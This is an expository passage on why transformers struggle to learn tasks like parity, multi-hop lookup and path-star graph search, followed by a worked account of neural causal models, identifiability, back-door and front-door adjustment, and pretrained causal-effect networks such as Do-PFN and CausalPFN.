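Star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP correctly predict that parity is hard, but probably for the wrong reason. Their proofs concern strings of unlimited length, whereas there are only 256 eight-bit strings, and a network with three million weights has ample room to store an answer for each. Yet with 65,536 training examples, the five runs ended with between 49.7 and 59.1 per cent accuracy on the training data. If the problem were too few examples, the network would have fitted those it had and failed on new ones. The likely obstacle is therefore the search for weights. Hahn and Rofin's transformers sometimes learned parity on much longer strings, which also suggests that the difficulty lies in training.

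Another case is checking whether a particular arrow appears in a list of arrows. All the expressivity theories except Star-free and C-RASP predict that this is easy, but small transformers failed when trained only on the final yes-or-no answer. Altabaa and colleagues then put the question before the list and labelled each arrow as a match or not. The same network solved the task at every size except 128, where its best run scored 87 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. This shows that a transformer of this size can represent and learn the lookup, but because the experiment changed both the order and the labels, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the labels.

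The language models failed on different tasks from the small transformers. They did well on the list of arrows but failed at majority and symbol lookup on long inputs, though small transformers had learned both. Architecture alone therefore doesn't predict what a trained model can do, even in a single pass. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at size 128.

### Easy to express, hard to learn end to end

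Two hops are one hop done twice, and the five expressivity theories other than C-RASP predict that both are easy. But in the same-length test, transformers solved two hops only at size 8 and never solved three hops.

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, prove that a closely related task has this gap between expressing and learning. In their example, the input states that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and the network has to work out when John plays. To do this, it must combine those facts with one it has already learned, that quarterback is a position in football. In the mathematical version, an item goes through k such rounds. Each round applies one rearrangement of N items that the network has to learn and another that the input supplies.

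A transformer can represent k rounds of this computation with log₂ k + 1 layers. The first layer computes one round from every starting point, the second joins pairs of these into two rounds, the third joins those into four, and so on. Eight rounds take four layers, and 1,024 take eleven.

Learning from k-round examples alone is much harder. Wang and colleagues prove that a statistical-query learner, which sees only averages, needs either a number of queries or a level of precision exponential in k. The obstacle is similar to the one for parity, because getting only some of the rounds right gives almost no signal in the final answer. If the training data also include examples with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k rounds, gradient descent provably succeeds with a number of examples polynomial in N and k. This works whether the short examples come first or all lengths are mixed together. The proof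 covers a simplified transformer made only of attention layers.

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) trained transformers that reuse their layers in a loop. To answer questions combining more than two facts, they generally had to be trained on easier questions before harder ones. The experiment added three-fact questions only after the transformers reached 95 per cent accuracy on new two-fact questions. Altabaa and colleagues trained on two-hop or three-hop examples alone, which may be why their networks failed.

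Writing out the steps can also help. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies depth-first search, which follows arrows until it reaches a dead end and then backs up to try another branch. The paper proves that a two-layer transformer can learn this method from written-out searches and apply it to new graphs, provided the training data are specially designed. All six expressivity theories predict that it is hard for a transformer to decide in a single pass whether a path exists, and Altabaa and colleagues' transformers failed at this even on graphs with eight points.

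### A path that next-token training misses

Language models usually learn by predicting the next token of a text, given the correct tokens before it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task in which this help gets in the way. The graph is a star, with several arms leading out from a start point. The network receives all the arrows in random order, the start and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path. For example:

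7→3, 3→9, 9→4, 7→5, 5→2, 2→8; start 7, goal 4.

The answer is 7, 3, 9, 4. Only the choice between 3 and 5 is difficult, and the simplest way to make it is to work backwards from 4 to 9 to 3. But in training, a network that has to predict 9 is already given the 3 before it, so it only needs to find the arrow that starts at 3. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer.

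Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 such graphs until the networks fitted them perfectly. On new graphs with d arms, the networks chose the right arm about one time in d, which is no better than guessing. Given a random first step, they nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. But the same designs learned the task well when trained to write the path backwards, because each step is then a single lookup.

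They argue that the network quickly learns to predict all the later tokens using the shortcut, which leaves only the first step to teach it how to trace an arm. That step is correct only if every lookup in the chain is correct. With 10 candidate operations for each of 5 lookups, there are 100,000 combinations, and a nearly correct one gets no credit. Replacing the revealed answer with blanks removes the shortcut. Networks trained this way solved some of the easier graphs, but in most cases couldn't fit the training data.

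Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes the broader conclusion that next-token training is inadequate for planning. Frydenlund's earlier paper, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), had proved that a transformer can represent the solution to the path-star task with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the length of the graph's arms. In the 2025 experiments, standard training still failed on a graph with just nine points, even with 100 million fresh examples, so the failure was not due to a shortage of data.

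The task became learnable after small changes, such as hiding some of the earlier answer tokens at random or listing the arrows of each arm in order. Frydenlund argues that the task is hard because it gives the network no smaller versions of the problem to learn from, and that hiding tokens creates them. If the network can't see the 3 when it has to predict 9, it must trace back one step from 4, which is part of the work needed to find 3. The success of these changes refutes the general claim that next-token training can't teach a network to look ahead, but they worked less well as the arms became longer or more numerous.

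In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead trained networks to predict several tokens ahead. On a star with two arms of five points, using 500,000 examples, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent. They then replaced the star with a tree that branches at every step, where the shortcut doesn't work. Next-token training began to succeed, but predicting extra tokens still did better in most settings. This supports Frydenlund's view that the shortcut is only part of the problem. In a small network, Huang and colleagues found that predicting the extra token trains the first layer to find the goal, so that the second layer can step backwards from it.

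Training a network to predict extra tokens does not always solve the problem. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), networks that predicted four tokens at once failed on a graph with five arms of length five, while a network trained to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear solved it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used another objective with the original 200,000 examples and reports nearly 100 per cent accuracy on every star graph tested.

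The most surprising reply keeps next-token training but stores the graph in the network's weights instead of the prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2026), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues used one huge star for all examples and had the network memorise its arrows in both directions. They trained it on the full paths to some endpoints and tested it on the others. It succeeded, including on the difficult first step, although its training had not shown it how to trace an arm one arrow at a time.

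Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the network had learned a list of numbers for each point that reflects its place in the whole graph. Points on the same arm have similar lists even if they never occurred together, so finding the right arm takes roughly one comparison. If the network had stored the arrows as separate facts, it would have had to chain many lookups, which should be exponentially hard to learn. The researchers show that the usual explanations, such as limited storage or training on paths, don't account for why the network learned these lists instead.

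## Diet and blood pressure: four networks that fit the same data

With parities and star graphs, the training data determined the answer, but the weights were hard to find. An example from Xia and colleagues involves two yes/no variables, and anyone can set the weights by hand. However, the learner can't work out the effect of a change in diet from the data, no matter how many examples it has.

The variables are diet, D, which is 1 for people who eat a lot of vegetables, and blood pressure, B, which is 1 for people whose blood pressure is high. The numbers are invented. Out of every 256 people:

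| | Normal blood pressure (B=0) | High blood pressure (B=1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few vegetables (D=0) | 34 | 78 | 112 |
| Many vegetables (D=1) | 90 | 54 | 144 |

High blood pressure affects 54 of the 144 people who eat many vegetables (37.5 per cent) and 78 of the other 112 (69.6 per cent). A health official wants to know how common high blood pressure would be if everyone ate many vegetables, which is P(B=1 | do(D=1)).

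An ordinary network trained to predict B from D learns to output 0.375 for D=1, which is correct for people who already eat many vegetables. Whether 0.375 is also the right answer to the official's question depends on why those people eat them.

### The model behind the table

The table comes from a structural causal model with four hidden factors, here called A, C, E and F. A quarter of people have each factor, independently of the others. People eat many vegetables if they have neither A nor C. Their blood pressure follows in four steps:

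1. Start with B = 1 for people who eat few vegetables and B = 0 for people who eat many.
2. If the person has E, reverse the value.
3. If the person has C, set the value to 1.
4. If the person has F, reverse the value.

C is the confounder because it makes people eat few vegetables and also tends to raise their blood pressure. Xia and colleagues suggest ethnicity as an example.

If everyone eats many vegetables, everyone starts at 0. After the third step, the value is 1 for people with E or C or both, who make up 7/16 of the population. The last step reverses a quarter of all values, so

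P(B=1 | do(D=1)) = 7/16 × 3/4 + 9/16 × 1/4 = 30/64 ≈ 0.469.

The same calculation for few vegetables gives 42/64, or 0.656. Vegetables therefore help in this model, by about 19 percentage points. The gap in the table is larger, at 32 points, because people who eat few vegetables are also more likely to have C.

### Building the networks

Xia and colleagues define a neural causal model as a structural causal model in which a neural network computes each variable. Each network's inputs are other variables and random numbers between 0 and 1 that represent unobserved factors. As before, do(D=1) means replacing the network for D with the constant 1. They build four such models of diet and blood pressure, each from a few threshold units.

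Network 1 has no hidden common cause. It draws a random number u and sets D = 1 if u is at least 112/256. It then draws a second number and compares it with a threshold that depends on D, so that B = 1 for 78/112 of the people with D = 0 and 54/144 of the people with D = 1. The only link between D and B is the effect of D on B, so if D is set to 1, the probability that B = 1 is 0.375, as the table suggests.

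Network 2 reverses the direction of causation. It first sets B = 1 for 132 of 256 people, then assigns a diet with many vegetables to 54 of those 132 and to 90 of the other 124, as if high blood pressure made people less likely to eat many vegetables. Changing someone's diet doesn't affect their blood pressure in this network, so the answer is 132/256, or 0.516.

Networks 3 and 4 compute D in the same way as network 1, but their network for B also receives u, so it can identify the people who usually eat few vegetables (those with u below 112/256) even after someone changes their diet. For people on their usual diets, both networks follow the table. If people who usually eat many vegetables switch to few, both networks predict high blood pressure for none of them. If people who usually eat few switch to many, network 3 predicts high blood pressure for all of them and network 4 for none.

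| Model | P(B=1 \| do(D=1)) | P(B=1 \| do(D=0)) | Effect of vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1: no common cause | 0.375 | 0.696 | 32 points lower |
| Network 2: reversed causation | 0.516 | 0.516 | none |
| Network 3: highest value | 0.648 | 0.305 | 34 points higher |
| Network 4: lowest value | 0.211 | 0.305 | 9 points lower |
| True model | 0.469 | 0.656 | 19 points lower |

All four networks reproduce the table of 256 people exactly. The usual loss for probabilities is the average of −log₂ of the probability a model gives to each person's data. All four networks score 1.91 bits, the lowest score any model can achieve. A test set from the same population could not distinguish them. Yet an official using network 1 would recommend vegetables, one using network 2 would see no benefit in them, and one using network 3 would warn against them.

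Networks 3 and 4 differ only when u is below 112/256 and D is 1. That combination never occurs in the data, because people with u that low eat few vegetables unless someone intervenes. It corresponds to the input (1,1) in the OR/XOR example, where one could see which row was missing. Here the gap can't be seen, because all four combinations of D and B occur and u is hidden.

### The range that the table allows

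The two extreme values follow from the table without any networks. Suppose everyone starts to eat many vegetables. Nothing changes for the 144 people who already did, and 54 of them have high blood pressure. Let q be the share of the other 112 who would have it on the new diet. Then

P(B=1 | do(D=1)) = 54/256 + q·112/256.

The table contains no information about q, because none of the 112 ate many vegetables. So q could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the answer could be anywhere from 54/256 (0.211) to 166/256 (0.648). Network 4 has q = 0, network 3 has q = 1, and the true model has q = 66/112 (0.589).

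More data would make the estimates of both ends of this range more precise, but the distance between them would remain 112/256, or about 44 percentage points. The estimate of the lower end is typically off by about 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 people and by about 0.04 with a million.

Adding more units would not help either. Networks 3 and 4 are small, and any larger model class that contains them still contains two perfect fits with different answers. A smaller class could produce a single answer, but this can hide the problem. If D has to come first and the network for B may not receive u, only the answer of network 1 remains, and it is wrong by 9 points.

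The effect of the diet, meaning the difference between the two interventions, is even less certain. By the same reasoning, P(B=1 | do(D=0)) lies between 78/256 and 222/256. The effect can therefore be anything from 66 points lower to 34 points higher. In general, the ends of this range are

−[P(D=0, B=1) + P(D=1, B=0)] and P(D=0, B=0) + P(D=1, B=1).

The lower end of the range is never positive and the upper end is never negative, so the range always includes zero. It is also always 100 points wide, half of the 200 points possible without any data. Without further assumptions, observing two yes/no variables can therefore never prove that one affects the other.

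### Why expressivity makes things worse

The four networks illustrate two results from Xia and colleagues. Neural causal models can match any discrete, loop-free structural causal model at all three levels, but matching the observed data almost never determines the upper two levels.

The proof of the first result sorts people by how they would respond. Each person in the diet example has a usual diet and one of four patterns of blood pressure. In the true model, the 256 people divide as follows:

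| Blood pressure | Usually few vegetables | Usually many vegetables |
|---|---|---|
| Normal on either diet | 16 | 0 |
| High only with many vegetables | 18 | 54 |
| High only with few vegetables | 30 | 90 |
| High on either diet | 48 | 0 |

These counts contain everything the four hidden factors contribute. A network can draw one random number between 0 and 1, use threshold units to find which of six intervals it falls in, and assign the diet and pattern for that interval. If the intervals have lengths 16/256, 18/256 and so on, the network agrees with the true model on every question. For example, if everyone ate many vegetables, 18 + 54 + 48 = 120 people in 256 would have high blood pressure, or 0.469 as before. Of the 78 people who eat few vegetables and have high blood pressure, 48, or 62 per cent, would still have it if they ate many.

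The general proof uses the same construction with more variables. However complicated the hidden causes are, they only determine which of finitely many response patterns occurs, and a network of threshold units can compute any function on a finite set. The match is exact, unlike in the 1989 theorems, where some error ε always remained. But choosing the interval lengths requires already knowing the true model.

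The second result follows from the first. Suppose two structural causal models produce the same observations but respond differently to an intervention. By the first result, each model has a network that matches it at every level, so the two networks fit the data equally well but predict different effects of the intervention. A model class that couldn't represent one of the two might have avoided this conflict, but a universal class can represent both.

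The eight counts in the table of response patterns add up to 256, so seven of them can vary freely. The observed table has four entries with a fixed sum, so it determines only three numbers. Perfect trials of both diets would determine two more, leaving two undetermined.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The second result adapts the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues to networks. In their terms, a higher level "collapses" to a lower one, for a given true model, if every model that agrees with the true one on the lower level also agrees with it on the higher level. They proved that the set of models for which any collapse occurs has measure zero.

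A set has measure zero if it takes up none of the available volume. A line on a dartboard has no area, so a dart with an infinitely fine point has probability zero of landing on it, even though the line contains infinitely many points. Similarly, a causal model chosen at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of having a collapse.

Bareinboim and colleagues show that, for the step from observing to acting, this collapse never happens, which is a stronger result than "almost never". If the variables affect one another, one can build a second model that fits the same data, in which a single hidden cause sets all the variables and none affects any other. For diet and blood pressure, the hidden cause would pick one of the four cells of the observed table, each with its observed probability. Changing the diet would then have no effect on blood pressure, as in network 2.

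If the variables do not affect one another, one can add an effect without changing the data, so a lack of correlation doesn't prove that a treatment does nothing. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, two hidden factors act like fair coins. Patients receive the treatment if the coins match and recover if the first coin is heads, so treatment and recovery are uncorrelated in the records. Suppose the treatment would also cure patients whose coins show tails and then heads. These patients never receive it, because their coins don't match, so the records stay the same. But if everyone received the treatment, 75 per cent would recover instead of 50 per cent.

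There are exceptions in which the results of acting do determine what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that in every trial a lamp is on exactly when its switch is on. Then every model that fits the trials implies that a lit lamp would certainly have been dark if the switch had been off.

Most cases are not like this. In a trial, half the treated patients and half the untreated patients might survive. The treatment could have no effect, or it could save the half who would have died without it and kill the half who would have lived. The trial gives the same result either way. But if a patient took the treatment and died, the probability that they would have survived without it is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

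Even perfect trials of both diets would not determine what share of the 78 people with few vegetables and high blood pressure would still have had it on the other diet. The trial of many vegetables shows that 120 people in 256 would have high blood pressure on that diet. Subtracting the 54 who already eat many vegetables and have high blood pressure leaves 66 among the 112 people who usually eat few. At least 78 + 66 − 112 = 32 of these 66 people, and at most all 66, must also be among the 78. The trials therefore only narrow the share to between 41 and 85 per cent, and the true figure is 62 per cent.

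### Does the result depend on the measure?

A case can have measure zero and still matter, because real mechanisms aren't drawn from a smooth distribution. Engineers, for example, deliberately build lamps that follow their switches. The theorem also concerns only exact determination. If a lamp follows a randomly flipped switch in 99.9 per cent of trials, there is no collapse, but in at least 99.8 per cent of the trials where the lamp was lit, it would have been dark with the switch off, which is a good enough answer for practical purposes.

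In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021), who proved the original theorem with two coauthors, prove a version that uses no measure. They replace measure zero with a topological idea of smallness. A set is nowhere dense if every region, however small, contains a smaller region that the set misses entirely, and a set is meagre if it is the union of a sequence of nowhere dense sets. Neither kind of smallness implies the other, since the number line can be split into a meagre part and a part of measure zero. Ibeling and Icard show that the models in which the third level collapses to the second form a meagre set. They also confirm, without a measure, that the second level never collapses to the first.

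The topological version also limits what testing can establish. Ibeling and Icard call a hypothesis verifiable if some series of tests eventually accepts it when it is true, while keeping the chance of wrongly accepting it below a fixed limit. They prove that no assumption strong enough to settle all counterfactual questions is verifiable, even for a learner who can repeat every conceivable experiment any number of times. For example, one failure would refute the hypothesis that the lamp always follows the switch, but a million successes wouldn't rule out a failure rate of one in a billion. The result holds even if the learner knows the order in which the variables arise.

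So the choice of measure matters little. It doesn't matter at all for the official's question, which is about the step from observing to acting, where there are no exceptions.

### A learner with a sensible prior

One might object that networks 3 and 4 are absurd, since nobody believes that eating vegetables would give high blood pressure to everyone who now avoids them. A sensible learner would start with a prior that gives such models very little weight.

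This is reasonable and can produce a better estimate. Suppose the learner treats all values of q as equally likely, whatever the table is. Its best estimate of P(B=1 | do(D=1)) is then 110/256, or 0.430, which is closer to the true 0.469 than network 1's estimate. The 95 per cent credible interval runs from 0.22 to 0.64.

The data cannot improve this prior. By Bayes' rule, a learner multiplies the prior probability of each q by the probability of the data given that q. The probability of the data is the same for every q, because q has no effect on what anyone observes. After data from a billion people, the learner knows the table almost perfectly, but its probabilities for q have not changed. If two learners start with different priors over q, no amount of shared data will make them agree.

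Enough data can override the preference for simple functions described earlier, such as the bias towards gentle curves in Wilson's polynomials, but no amount of observational data can do the same for a bias about q. A learner that assumes hidden common causes are rare will settle near 0.375, even though the true model has a hidden common cause.

A prior can also give positive probability to a set of measure zero, for instance a 50 per cent chance that there is no hidden common cause. The theorem allows this, and it may be wise if the learner knows about physiology or about trials of similar diets. But the knowledge about interventions then comes from outside the table. Bareinboim and colleagues likewise conclude from their theorem that answering a question at one level takes knowledge from that level or a higher one. They add that the theorem does not make causal inference impossible in general,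 since suitable assumptions can supply what the data lack.

### How wide the bounds are

The hierarchy theorem establishes that the data leave some causal questions open, but not how wide the range of possible answers is. For P(B=1 | do(D=1)), the width of the range is the share of people with D = 0. If 99 per cent of people already ate many vegetables, the table would leave a range of one percentage point for the result of giving them to everyone, and 99 points for the result of taking them away from everyone.

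The table shows that if everyone ate many vegetables, between 21 and 65 per cent of people would have high blood pressure. Either limit may be enough for an official's decision. In the earlier drug example, treated patients survived far more often than untreated ones, but the records alone showed only that between about 22 and 93 per cent would survive if everyone took the drug. The true figure was 25 per cent. An analyst could have seen from this range that the records did not establish a benefit, though not that the drug was harmful.

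The ends of the range can be learned, since they depend only on the observed distribution. Xia and colleagues search for them with gradient descent. They train two networks on the same data, adding a term to the loss that pushes the causal answer up in one network and down in the other. If the two answers meet, the data and the assumptions built into the networks determine the effect. For diet and blood pressure, the two answers would end up near those of networks 3 and 4, even with the correct causal diagram, which rules out only network 2.

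The search benefits from expressivity, because a rich class of networks can reach both extremes of the range. But if training by gradient descent stops before it reaches them, the range will look narrower than it is, and an unidentifiable effect may be mistaken for an identifiable one.

Experimental data would narrow the range much faster than more observational data. Xia and colleagues quote Judea Pearl's often-cited claim that deep-learning systems will never answer questions about interventions, but it applies only to systems with purely observational data and no causal model. If researchers gave many vegetables to 1,000 people chosen at random, the share with high blood pressure would be within about 3 percentage points of 46.9 per cent in 95 trials out of 100. That would usually be enough to reject all four networks, which a million more rows of the original table could not do.

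## Recovering a causal effect by adding assumptions

Observational data alone can't determine the effect of an intervention, so an analyst has to add an assumption. The most common one is about why people received the treatment they did.

Suppose the records of 1,000 patients show whether their illness was mild (Z = 1) or severe (Z = 0), whether they took a drug (X) and whether they recovered (Y). Half the patients had a mild illness, and 80 per cent of them took the drug, compared with 20 per cent of those with a severe illness.

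| Illness | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Did not take it | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 400 | 240 (60%) | 100 | 70 (70%) |
| Severe | 100 | 20 (20%) | 400 | 120 (30%) |
| All | 500 | 260 (52%) | 500 | 190 (38%) |

Overall, patients who took the drug recovered more often, by 14 percentage points. Yet among the mild cases they recovered less often, by 10 points, and the same is true among the severe cases. The drug appears to help in the bottom row because most of the people who took it were mildly ill.

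Adjustment corrects for this by giving each group its share of the whole population:

P(Y=1 | do(X=x)) = Σ_z P(Y=1 | X=x, Z=z)·P(Z=z)

If everyone took the drug, 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40 per cent would recover. If no one did, 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 50 per cent would. The estimated effect has changed from 14 points better to 10 points worse.

The formula is valid only under ignorability, the assumption that among equally ill patients, those who took the drug and those who didn't would have recovered equally often if all had taken it, and equally often if none had. This would be false if, for example, doctors also considered age and older patients recovered less often. The formula also requires that every severity group include both patients who took the drug and patients who didn't, that the treatment be the same for everyone who receives it, and that one patient's treatment not affect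 other patients. The table shows whether each group includes both kinds of patient, but *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026), a practical introduction to the field, calls ignorability untestable in practice. Without ignorability, the effect of the drug could be anything from 43 points worse to 57 points better, and recording how ill patients were doesn't narrow that range.

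The same 1,000 rows can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose doctors recorded severity a week after treatment, the drug itself turns many severe cases into mild ones, and nothing else connects treatment with recovery. Then the raw comparison is correct, and the drug raises recovery from 38 to 52 per cent. Adjusting for severity would remove the improvement the drug causes. The analyst cannot tell from the rows which story is true, and so has to know when and how someone measured Z.

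### A hidden confounder and a measured pathway

Adjustment of this kind requires a record of the confounder, and the diet example had none. Xia and colleagues show that a different measurement can solve the problem. They add each person's sodium intake to the data:

| Diet | Sodium | People | Of these, high blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few vegetables | low | 28 | 15 |
| Few vegetables | high | 84 | 63 |
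| Many vegetables | low | 108 | 27 |
| Many vegetables | high | 36 | 27 |

We assume that diet affects blood pressure only through sodium, and that the hidden factor, which influences both diet and blood pressure, has no direct influence on sodium. The calculation then splits into two parts, each of which we can estimate from the data.

Nothing confounds diet and sodium, so the raw comparison gives the effect of diet on sodium. With many vegetables, 36/144 = 25 per cent of people have a high intake. Sodium and blood pressure are confounded, but only by way of diet, which is on record. Adjusting for diet gives the share with high blood pressure if everyone's sodium were high,

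63/84 × 112/256 + 27/36 × 144/256 = 0.75,

and if everyone's were low,

15/28 × 112/256 + 27/108 × 144/256 = 0.375.

If everyone ate many vegetables, a quarter would have high sodium and the rest low, so the share with high blood pressure would be 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.375 = 0.469. This is the true share, even though nobody has measured the hidden factor. With data on diet and blood pressure alone, we could only narrow it to between 0.211 and 0.648.

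This method is called front-door adjustment, and adjusting for a recorded confounder is called back-door adjustment. Both follow from the do-calculus, a set of rules that Judea Pearl published in 1995 for turning questions about interventions into calculations on observed data. The rules are complete, meaning that they yield a formula for any effect that a causal diagram makes identifiable.

The answer depends on the diagram being correct. If vegetables also lowered blood pressure through potassium, the calculation would leave out that part of the effect. No data on these three variables could reveal the mistake, because every possible table of diet, sodium and blood pressure is compatible with the assumed diagram.

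### Building a diagram into a network

Xia and colleagues build such assumptions into a neural causal model by restricting each network's inputs. Each variable's network receives only the variables with arrows into it. Networks for variables that share an unobserved cause also share a random input. In the sodium example, the network for diet receives a random number u, the network for sodium receives diet and its own random number, and the network for blood pressure receives sodium and u, but not diet.

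Any model built this way that reproduces the table gives 0.469 for P(B=1 | do(D=1)). Xia and colleagues construct one by hand, and it gives the same probability as the true model even though its equations look nothing like the true model's. So a network can give the correct effect of an intervention without recovering the mechanism behind it, as long as the diagram is right.

Xia and colleagues prove that even under this restriction, every structural causal model with finitely many discrete variables and no loops has a neural causal model with the same diagram that matches it on all observations and all interventions. This is possible because the diagram limits each network's inputs but not the function it computes from them, and one random number can replace any number of hidden causes.

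The next theorem connects this with the do-calculus. An effect is identifiable from a diagram if and only if all neural causal models that have this diagram and fit the data give the same value for the effect. If the effect is identifiable, these models must give the same value because they are themselves structural causal models. The converse requires expressive networks, because models from a narrow class can all give the same wrong value.

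Xia and colleagues give an example of such a class. Its models have the correct diagram for diet and blood pressure, including the hidden common cause, but each computes blood pressure as the XOR of diet and a hidden yes/no factor. People with the factor have high blood pressure only if they eat few vegetables, and people without it only if they eat many. On the original table of 256 people, diet and blood pressure differ for 78 + 90 = 168 people, who must therefore have the factor. Every model in the class that fits then implies that

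P(B=1 | do(D=1)) = 88/256 ≈ 0.344.

The true figure is 0.469. The agreement comes from the XOR, which nobody had a reason to assume. Expressivity made things worse for a learner that picks a single model that fits, but it also makes agreement among models trustworthy.

### Two networks pulled apart

Nobody can compare all the models that fit, so Xia and colleagues use the search described earlier, in which they train one copy of the model towards a high causal answer and another towards a low one. If Q is the causal probability in question, the first copy minimises

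−(average log-probability of the data) − λ·log Q,

which rewards a high value of Q. The second has log(1 − Q) in place of log Q, which rewards a low one. The constant λ starts at 1 and falls to 0.001, so that by the end of training the fit to the data counts for nearly everything. The method accepts the answer if the two copies agree to within a small threshold.

They tested this on eight diagrams of yes/no variables. The effect is identifiable in four of them, including the back-door and front-door cases, but not in the other four. One of the unidentifiable cases is the "bow", in which a treatment affects an outcome and a hidden cause affects both, as with diet and blood pressure. For each diagram they generated 20 random true models, drew 10,000 examples from each and trained for 3,000 epochs (passes through the data). They repeated each trial four times and declared the effect identifiable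 if the average gap between the two copies, plus a margin for chance, was below a threshold of 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05.

For the unidentifiable effects, the gap opened quickly and stayed open, and accuracy was high throughout training (perfect for the bow). For the identifiable effects, the gap closed slowly, and accuracy rose only as training went on. Stopping early would therefore mostly have made the method miss identifiable effects, which is the safer mistake. Accuracy also depends on the threshold chosen for the gap. In a preliminary round, most of the final gaps for identifiable effects were below 0.03 and most of the others were above it, but no threshold separated them perfectly. The researchers could see this because they knew which effects were identifiable, which a user with a new problem would not know.

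Xia and colleagues also measured how well the models estimate the four identifiable effects, using between 1,000 and a million examples. They compared them with a model trained without the diagram, whose estimate was its raw comparison of treated and untreated cases. Both models fitted the observed data better with more examples, but the one without the diagram still got three of the four effects wrong. This was inevitable, because the researchers had adjusted the true models for those three until the raw comparison differed from the effect by at least 0.05. It got the fourth right because there the raw comparison equals the effect. The neural causal models also did about as well as a specialised statistical method for estimating such effects, which is a more informative result.

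The guarantee behind the method assumes perfect optimisation, which Xia and colleagues say is rarely achieved. They also say that nobody fully understands how errors in fitting the observed data affect the causal answer. The eight diagrams were small, and deciding identifiability for all of them took about 150 hours of GPU time. A program based on the do-calculus can decide identifiability with certainty, so they suggest running one first and training a network only to estimate the effects it finds identifiable.

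Optimisation cannot correct a wrong diagram. If an analyst leaves out the hidden cause of diet and blood pressure, the two copies will both give 0.375, and that answer will pass the method's check. Agreement between the copies shows that the assumptions are strong enough to determine an answer, but not whether they are true.

### Networks pretrained on simulated worlds

Since 2025, several groups have trained networks that estimate a causal effect from a table of observational data, without needing a causal diagram from the user. The network returns its estimate in a single pass, with no further training. The estimate still depends on causal assumptions.

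Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, describe one such network, a transformer with 7.3 million weights. Each step of its training has four parts:

1. A program draws a random structural causal model with up to ten variables. Each variable is a simple nonlinear function of its direct causes, plus random noise.
2. The program simulates between 10 and 2,200 rows of observational data from this model.
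3. It also simulates interventions on a yes/no treatment in the same model.
4. The transformer reads the observational rows and predicts the outcomes of the interventions, and gradient descent adjusts its weights.

Training covered millions of these simulated worlds and took 48 hours on a single graphics card. Robertson and colleagues then tested Do-PFN on six kinds of causal structure, with 100 simulated datasets each. It predicted the results of interventions much better than standard regression methods, and nearly as well as methods that received the true diagram. They also trained a network on the same simulated worlds to predict ordinary observations instead of interventions. That network did significantly worse, so Do-PFN's improvement came from the simulated interventions and not just from the design or the variety of the data.

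Do-PFN also did well on two real datasets, on smartphone sales and law school grades. But nobody had run the interventions, so the researchers took the "true" effects from a model they had fitted using a widely accepted causal diagram. The tests therefore show that Do-PFN's estimates agree with the effects that diagram implies.

In *CausalPFN*, Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) instead use a simulator in which every world satisfies ignorability. They take a real or synthetic table, let some of its columns determine each row's chance of treatment, and use two other columns as the average outcomes with and without treatment. The network trained on these worlds has 18.8 million weights, according to *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026), which trains networks of this type on both outcomes at once. On 310 standard test problems,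 CausalPFN had the best average rank at estimating how effects vary between individuals, ahead of methods that experts tune for each dataset. However, the recorded variables in these problems are sufficient for adjustment, as they are in CausalPFN's training.

A 2026 evaluation, *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, included data where they are not sufficient. These are some of its average errors, where lower is better:

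| Method | Back-door data | Front-door data |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Do-PFN | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Predictive network plus a method suited to the setting | 0.14 | 0.23 |

CausalPFN's error more than doubled on the front-door data, where a hidden confounder violates its assumption. Do-PFN's error hardly changed, as expected of a network trained on many kinds of structure, but it was fairly large in both settings. Ordinary predictive networks combined with a method that someone had chosen for the setting had the lowest errors. Their lead over CausalPFN was small on the back-door data compared with the variation between tests, but it was large on the front-door data, where knowing the structure helped more than pretraining.

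### What the simulator assumes

The pretrained networks don't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because their training data includes the results of interventions, though only simulated ones. Their causal information comes from the people who wrote the simulator. In Bayesian terms, the simulator is a prior over causal models, and training makes the networks approximate the answer Bayes' rule would give under that prior.

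Given the same original diet table, an ideal network would therefore arrive at 0.375 if it was pretrained only on worlds without hidden common causes, and at 0.430 if it was pretrained with the even prior over q described earlier.

Balazadeh and colleagues prove a general version of this. With unlimited data, the ideal estimate converges on the true effect, for almost every world the simulator can produce, if and only if the simulator contains only worlds whose effects are identifiable. In a presentation of the work, they give an example of three worlds that produce the same data but in which the quantity of interest is 0, 2 and 10 respectively. If the true value is 2, the estimate will not converge on it, however much data is available.

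*FADO* (2026), which studies networks pretrained to give causal explanations, proves that such an estimate instead approaches the average of the answers that fit the data, weighted by the prior. This average may be wrong in every world in the simulator. For example, if a simulator gives equal weight to two worlds that fit the diet table, with answers of 0.375 and 0.211, the network's estimate will approach 0.293.

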